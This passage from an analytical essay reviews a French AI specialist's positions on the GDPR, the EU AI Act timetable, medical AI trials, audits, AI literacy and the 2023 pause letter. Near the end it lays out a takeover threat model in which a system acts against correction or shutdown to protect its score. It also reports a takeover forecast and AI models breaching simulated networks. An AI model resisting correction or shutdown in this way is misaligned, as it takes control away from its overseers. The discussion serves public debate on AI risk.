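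This exposes a gap in Jean's safeguard, though it doesn't refute her argument, since she had called DataJust an interesting idea and never said that it worked. Under the decree, the tool was also meant to inform victims and insurers so that they could settle out of court, where no judge takes the final decision. A victim who trusted a figure that was too low might have accepted it.

### The GDPR as a liberal text

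Jean's model of good regulation is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use and movement of personal data. She told de Maupeou that it strikes an exemplary balance between protecting citizens' data and letting data circulate between member states. In the 2025 conversation with Philippe, she went further and called it a "liberal" text, designed mainly to make European personal data easier to use. When people tell her that the GDPR stops them from doing something, she answers that the law allows it and that they aren't making the effort.

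The regulation's full title partly supports this, as it mentions both the protection of individuals and the free movement of data. Under its first article, member states may not restrict that movement on data protection grounds. But the same article protects fundamental rights, and it does not make protection the secondary aim.

Jean's example of failure is Covid-19, when each country built its own tracing application. She has a good case that the law was not to blame, because several countries connected their applications under the same GDPR, while France had chosen an incompatible centralised design. Her explanation is weaker for hospital records, because the GDPR lets each country add its own conditions for health data. A company that wants mammograms from five countries may face five sets of rules however hard it tries. Infra would benefit from the large European databases Jean wants,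 but so would any university doing the same research.

### How much of this is in the AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that sets duties according to a system's level of risk. That October, Jean told de Maupeou that its tone was "conservative" and asked whether "high-risk" algorithms would be banned. The proposal would have let companies sell high-risk systems that met certain conditions, and banned only a short, separate list of practices. The final Act, adopted in 2024, works the same way and is closer to Jean's position than her warning suggests.

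Article 5 of the Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except in narrow cases such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack. A system that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, like a passport gate, falls outside this ban and the high-risk list. The Act also bans using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. It does not ban predicting where crime will happen, so it is more permissive here than Jean, who objected to both. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists justice among the high-risk areas, and a tool like DataJust for judges would be allowed under conditions.

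Article 10 covers Jean's concern about training data. Developers of high-risk systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for possible biases and take measures against them. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is less than Jean asked for, because the organisation that made the decision can answer without running any particular explainability calculation.

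Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Parliament's reason was that the guidance and technical standards companies needed were not ready. In December 2026 the position is as follows:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
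| Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that generates sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 10 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the two high-risk dates. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2027 to uses including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from 2028 to products including medical devices. Software that reads mammograms normally counts as a medical device, so products like Infra's would get the longest delay. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies.

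Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed duties, so lawyers could argue over whether it already applies. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and in practice it is hard to use before the rules for those systems start. The GDPR already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions, but it doesn't require explainability calculations either. Jean complained in 2021 that no rule required them, and that is still largely true for hiring and lending software.

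One part of the amendment already makes bias testing easier. Developers can't check whether software treats people of Algerian origin differently unless they have data on origin, which is sensitive data under the GDPR. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment widens the legal basis for using such data to detect bias. Broader changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

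Jean gave no verdict on the final AI Act in the conversation with Philippe, seven months after it entered into force, or in the podcast a year later. The closest she came was to tell BNP Paribas Personal Finance that norms extinguish creativity while constraints reveal it, quoting a piece she wrote with a friend, Erwan Le Noan. She was talking about the cost and energy use of large models, so it would be wrong to read the remark as a rejection of the Act, though it fits badly with her earlier demand for rules.

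### A medicine that keeps changing

Jean demands that companies test algorithms "as is done with medicines." Medical AI has now been through a trial of this kind, although Jean does not use it as an example. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their breast screening mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms.

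The trial tested the whole procedure, including the radiologist, so it measured what matters to a patient, which no explainability calculation can do. But even with 106,000 women, it was too small to answer the important question of whether AI reduces the number of cancers that appear between two screenings. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than two women in a thousand had such a cancer, so the difference came to roughly ten women, which could easily be due to chance.

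Waiting for those cancers to appear takes about two years, and a software company may replace its algorithm several times in that period, whereas a medicine stays the same. The trial is evidence only for the version that the radiologists used, and a later version trained on other images might do better or worse. Hospitals also buy new scanners, which changes the images even if the software stays the same. Repeating a trial of this size after each update would be impossible. The AI Act instead requires developers to describe planned changes in advance, reassess the system after other substantial changes and monitor it in use. Jean's comparison with medicines would be stronger if it included this monitoring, since doctors also keep reporting side effects after a medicine is approved.

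When hiring software rejects an applicant, the employer never learns how well that person would have done the job, whereas a cancer that screening missed eventually shows up. Testers can still check the software for discrimination by sending in pairs of applications that differ only in the name or sex and comparing the answers, but this doesn't show whether the software picks good employees.

### Who should do the checking

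Institut Montaigne, a privately funded French think tank, had already compared bias tests with tests for the side effects of medicines in its March 2020 report *Algorithmes : contrôle des biais S.V.P.* But it reached a different conclusion about the law, opposing a general law on algorithmic bias because existing discrimination laws already apply to algorithms and a new one might block innovation without solving the underlying problem. It also considered state checks of every algorithm before use unrealistic, since the GDPR had shown that no authority could do this for personal data. It wanted companies to do the testing, with stricter requirements and outside audits for algorithms that affect people's rights, safety or access to essential services.

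The think tank also trusts explanations less than Jean does. Understanding how an algorithm works doesn't guarantee that it is unbiased, so confidence has to come from test results. The lender's career-break example supports this. Jean has the better argument on the need for a law. The think tank admits that applying existing law to algorithms is difficult, and a rejected applicant can hardly sue over a pattern that only the employer's data would reveal. The AI Act combines parts of both positions. It is a general law, but it reserves its heavy duties for high-risk uses and leaves many of the checks to developers.

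That arrangement depends on the quality of the checks. *Auditer l'IA* (Guillaud, 2026) reviews *Auditing AI*, a short book by eleven specialists who see audits as a democratic safeguard. Guillaud worries that audits have become the main way of regulating AI everywhere, and that they will lose their force if they become the only one. One of the book's examples supports his concern. In 2016 ProPublica showed that Facebook let advertisers target people in discriminatory ways. Facebook repeatedly said it had fixed the problem, but it kept turning up in new audits. In 2022 the company settled with the US Justice Department, paid 115,000 dollars, removed the feature and accepted regular independent audits.

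Outsiders carried out the audits in this case without seeing the code, and the audits worked as tests. But for six years, nobody could make Facebook act on the results. Jean's comparison with medicines implies the remedy, although she doesn't develop it. A company can't sell a drug that fails its trials. The AI Act lets authorities take a non-compliant high-risk system off the market and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but a company selling biased recruitment software won't face those penalties under the high-risk rules before December 2027.

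## What the public should understand and which AI risks deserve attention

Rules for algorithms work better when the politicians who write them understand what they are regulating and when ordinary people notice that something has gone wrong. In *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?*, Jean argues that political leaders have a "duty to understand" algorithmic science. She told de Maupeou that understanding algorithms is also the best way for citizens to avoid being dominated by the machine.

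### How much is enough

In the March 2025 conversation that Firmin Le Bodo and colleagues published, the interviewer asked Jean whether politicians were fulfilling this duty. She explained what it requires without judging whether they were. Becoming an AI engineer takes years of study and practice, she said, and at some point "you have to do mathematics". But anyone can learn what AI does in practice, what it won't do and what the technical issues are.

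Jean told Preligens that schools should develop children's taste for science from kindergarten, since she still meets too many adults who call themselves "traumatised" by mathematics. She also thinks that employers should train their staff, and that technology companies have a moral obligation to make users understand, at least in broad terms, which data a tool collects and why. The GDPR already legally requires part of this, but a company can comply with a privacy notice that hardly anyone reads.

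Under Admission Post-Bac, the system that assigned French school leavers to university courses, knowing how the algorithm worked could help a pupil get a place. At a debate recorded in CNIL's *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017), Roger-François Gauthier praised the system for ending a "mafia-like" practice in which headteachers and inspectors allocated places in private. But it worked from pupils' own lists of wishes, and only some pupils could plan theirs strategically.

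Admission Post-Bac was also an explicit algorithm. Claude Kirchner, of the French computer science institute Inria, warned the same audience not to think only about machine learning, because simpler algorithms already affect people's lives and are easier to understand. A school course that covers only chatbots would leave out these simpler algorithms.

### Advisers who can do the mathematics

Jean wants ministries and local authorities to have AI advisers with real technical knowledge. She said a degree from the business school HEC doesn't qualify anyone for the job. She thinks governments need people like the AI specialist Victor Storchan, who helped conduct the interview, even if they know little about how the state works. Philippe agreed that the French state has too many lawyers and financiers and too few engineers.

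The proposal is sensible, but the justice ministry's DataJust project shows the risk of taking it too far. Even a brilliant engineer would have trained the software on the wrong figures without knowing why judges reduce some awards. The adviser needs to work with a lawyer, who probably needs the adviser's help too.

### ChatGPT in schools

When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, some people wanted to ban it from schools because pupils could use it for homework. Jean argued that it is a tool like any other, that people will have to get used to it, and that schools should perhaps change how they assess children. She didn't say how, but a teacher could have pupils write essays in class or defend them aloud.

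Jean wants schools to keep teaching skills that machines can perform. People who learned their multiplication tables can sense that a result is wrong before they can say why, and she thinks machines will never have this practical intuition. When Philippe said that some learning has to happen without technology, she agreed completely.

Bastani and colleagues tested something close to this with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but the pupils who used it then did 17% worse than the third group in an exam without AI. The pupils who got hints scored far higher than the third group in the practice sessions and about the same in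 the exam.

An exam without AI revealed that loss, but a new form of assessment would not have prevented it. The loss depended on the design of the tool, which Jean does not mention in her short remark about assessment.

Jean also worries that schools will adapt at different speeds and that AI will widen the gap between social classes. She comes from a working-class background and rose through education. Philippe replied that a revolution can also help outsiders, and Jean said she hadn't thought of that. She wondered whether all children should use AI tools early so that they start on equal terms.

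### How to judge talk about AI

In the BNP Paribas Personal Finance podcast, Jean advises listeners not to use words they couldn't explain to a neighbour, starting with "artificial intelligence". If they can't restate what a speaker said, she says, the speaker asserted it without explaining it. She recommends preferring people who speak with moderation and sometimes answer "I don't know". She also advises being wary of anyone who describes what will happen in 50 or 100 years and always imagines the worst, because such visions attract attention.

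The first test is excellent and takes no effort. The second catches vague talk, but a simple falsehood passes it easily, and a correct explanation of how engineers adjust a trillion parameters may fail it with most listeners. Motives are a reason to check a claim, but they can't show that it is false. "I don't know" is probably the most useful sign, though it is awkward for Jean's own view of extinction.

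Jean had already argued against extreme views of algorithms in a May 2021 column for the weekly magazine *Le Point*, "La science des algorithmes n'est pas manichéenne" ("The science of algorithms is not divided into pure good and pure evil"). Cursus' *Extracting Bias from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an article for teachers, draws on the column. It argues that developers have to correct biases, but that algorithms are tools and "fundamentally neutral".

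A year later, Jean made the same point to The Agility Effect and explained where she thinks the fear comes from. Algorithms are intangible and everywhere. They affect diagnoses, credit and the choice of a partner, and several have caused scandals over discrimination. When journalists, politicians and friends then describe them badly, people reject the whole discipline.

Calling algorithms "neutral" is a stronger claim than Jean's own phrase, "neither good nor bad". The historian Melvin Kranzberg put it better in the 1980s when he said that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. A recommendation algorithm, for example, is not neutral, because somebody chose what it should maximise before anyone used it.

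### Does knowledge dispel fear?

If fear comes from the unknown, explanation should reduce it. A French poll at first seems to support this. The polling company Ifop presented the results at the CNIL event in January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT. About a third of respondents knew precisely what an algorithm was, and two thirds saw algorithms more as a threat than as an opportunity. People in the higher occupational groups were more likely to know precisely what an algorithm was (48%, compared with 22% of manual and clerical workers) and were also less worried.

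But class alone could produce this pattern. Take 1,000 people from each group and suppose that knowledge has no effect on worry. Half of the higher group worries and three quarters of the other group does, whatever they know (these two rates are invented):

| | Know what an algorithm is | Worried among them | Don't know | Worried among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher group | 480 | 240 | 520 | 260 |
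| Manual and clerical workers | 220 | 165 | 780 | 585 |
| Total | 700 | 405 (58%) | 1,300 | 845 (65%) |

The share of people who are worried is seven percentage points lower among those who know about the technology. This is because they more often belong to a group that worries less, not because of what they know. Members of that group perhaps worry less because they expect to gain from the technology.

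In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were usually more open to using it, both in international data and in six further studies. These people more often saw AI as magical and felt awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Yet they also tended to rate it as less capable and less ethical, and to find it more frightening.

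Jean may be right that people who understand AI less tend to fear it more, but that doesn't mean they avoid using it. Explaining how a tool works can make it less attractive. That is compatible with Jean's goals as a teacher, since she wants users to keep a healthy distance.

In *IA : un conflit de classe*, Guillaud (2026) thinks that attitudes to AI follow social class. In his circles, the enthusiasts come almost entirely from the top and the opponents from lower down, though he concedes that his worldview can be a little binary. He cites a Gallup poll from May 2026 in which Americans' opposition to data centres did not vary significantly with education. It did not vary significantly with income either, which counts as much against Guillaud's theory as against the idea that education removes fear. People may also oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills,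 whatever they think of AI.

### The 2023 pause letter

Jean attacks fear of AI most sharply in her criticism of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. She didn't sign it and says that no AI scientist she knows did. In the conversation with Philippe, she called the letter ideological and said it was based on communication, politics and marketing, with no scientific basis.

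Jean described the demand as a six-month stop to AI research and development, but the signatories only asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They added that they did not mean a pause in AI development generally, so work like Infra's could have continued. Jean also asked why the pause should last six months and not a year, a fair question because the letter contains no argument for that length.

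Her main practical objection is that nobody could have checked whether laboratories had stopped. A rough calculation helps here. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If a good chip of the time managed about 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the work required

2 × 10²⁵ / 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

That is about 2.3 million days of work for one chip, or three months for roughly 26,000 chips. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size, but they would have more trouble finding out what it was doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one to answer users' questions.

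In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how companies train AI models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, and the company would keep a record of its training. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training to see whether they got the same snapshots. No government had such a system in 2023, so a pause would have depended largely on the companies' word. Jean was right about 2023, but a future pause may be possible to check. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter had no tools of this kind to support it.

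### Who signed

Jean said that very few AI scientists signed the 2023 letter, apart from "two or three" lost souls. This understates their number and misrepresents their standing. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, the neural network pioneer John Hopfield, and several researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Bengio, did not sign. Jean has a point about the list as a whole, since most of the more than 30,000 eventual signatories were not AI scientists.

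Signatures on the pause letter are a poor measure of expert opinion, because someone may fear extinction and still think a six-month pause would be useless. Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of that Turing Award, did not sign it, but two months later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for making extinction risk a global priority.

Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to do so. Even allowing generously for this, such concern is common in the profession.

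It also weakens Jean's explanation of the alarm. She believes that AI is the first innovation to threaten intellectual jobs, that intellectuals dominate public debate, and that they are panicking about something they don't work on. That may be true of some French commentators, but Bengio and Hinton are AI researchers.

### Do distant fears hide present harms?

Jean argues that apocalyptic warnings make people look so far ahead that they miss today's problems. She lists discrimination, the environmental impact of hardware and software, damage to democracy, "digital labour" and the transformation of jobs. She says the signatories of the pause letter don't look at these problems.

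Days after the letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for their work on the harms of language models made much the same complaint as Jean. They argued that the letter dwelt on imaginary digital minds while companies were exploiting workers and concentrating power. But the signatories also raised propaganda and job losses, and asked for audits and for liability when AI causes harm, so the charge that they ignored the present is too strong. The letter does leave out discrimination and energy use.

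*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested whether such warnings distract people. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophe, its immediate effects on society or its benefits, and then said what worried them. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which still worried participants much more.

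This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Jean's argument, in which readers have a fixed amount of worry. The evidence doesn't cover newspapers, parliaments or research funders, which do have limited pages, hours and money. A minister who spends the autumn on extinction risk has less time for recruitment software. But a year after the letter, the European Union adopted the AI Act, whose high-risk rules mostly concern present uses, so the warnings didn't distract legislators very much, if at all.

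### "It won't happen"

Jean told Philippe flatly that AI will not exterminate humanity, and that the end of humanity "in 20, 30, 40, 50 years" is not one of the real threats. In the same answer, she said nobody can know what AI will do to employment in ten years, because nobody knows next year's technologies and because people will decide what AI becomes. Both reasons also apply to extinction, so by her own test for speakers, it would have been better to say she didn't know whether AI will cause it.

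She does have an argument underneath. An AI model is a statistical calculation, and what she fears is people with bad intentions. But the usual case for extinction risk needs neither a machine with feelings nor a villain. It runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train a system to achieve a high score on something they can measure, which is never quite what they want.
2. The system becomes better than people at planning and can act by itself.
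3. Correction or shutdown would lower the score, so the system acts to prevent it.
4. People fail to regain control, and the result is bad enough to kill everyone.

The first step already happens with hiring software that learns to agree with recruiters. The later steps are much more open to dispute, because developers might notice in time, or a loss of control might be terrible without killing everyone. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all of them happening is about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%, so people who differ moderately on each step can reach very different totals. The claim that "it won't happen" requires one of the steps to be practically impossible, and Jean doesn't identify which.

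She kept her position in the January 2026 podcast, where she gave the idea that AI will exterminate humanity as an example of "abusive extrapolation". Two prominent specialists said nearly the opposite at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to *Forbes Australia*. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, which is the first step described above. Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

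A takeover would not necessarily mean extinction, and neither speaker's reputation proves the forecast. But Jean's advice to distrust people who talk about the world in 50 or 100 years doesn't help much with this forecast, because Christiano works in the field and has named a period short enough for everyone to see whether he was wrong.

### The plateau

Jean said in the podcast that she would not be surprised if innovation reached a plateau, because large models take so much money and energy to train and run. She thought a slowdown had already begun. She sees this as a normal stage and expects progress to resume as engineers respond with more efficient servers, algorithms that need less data, and data transmission by light.

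Measurements from late 2026 don't show a slowdown in what models can do. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and no active defenders. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

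Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate that amounts to roughly tenfold growth in ten months.

Jean gave no date for the plateau, so it may still come. The constraints she named are real. According to a November 2026 report by Asianet Newsable, the International Energy Agency sees delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment limiting the growth of data centres. But her claim that innovation was already slowing in January doesn't fit the evidence. Engineers have found ways to do more with each unit of computing power, as she expected, but without a plateau first. These gains haven't reduced the demand for energy, because cheaper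 computing also encourages people to use more of it. The agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030.
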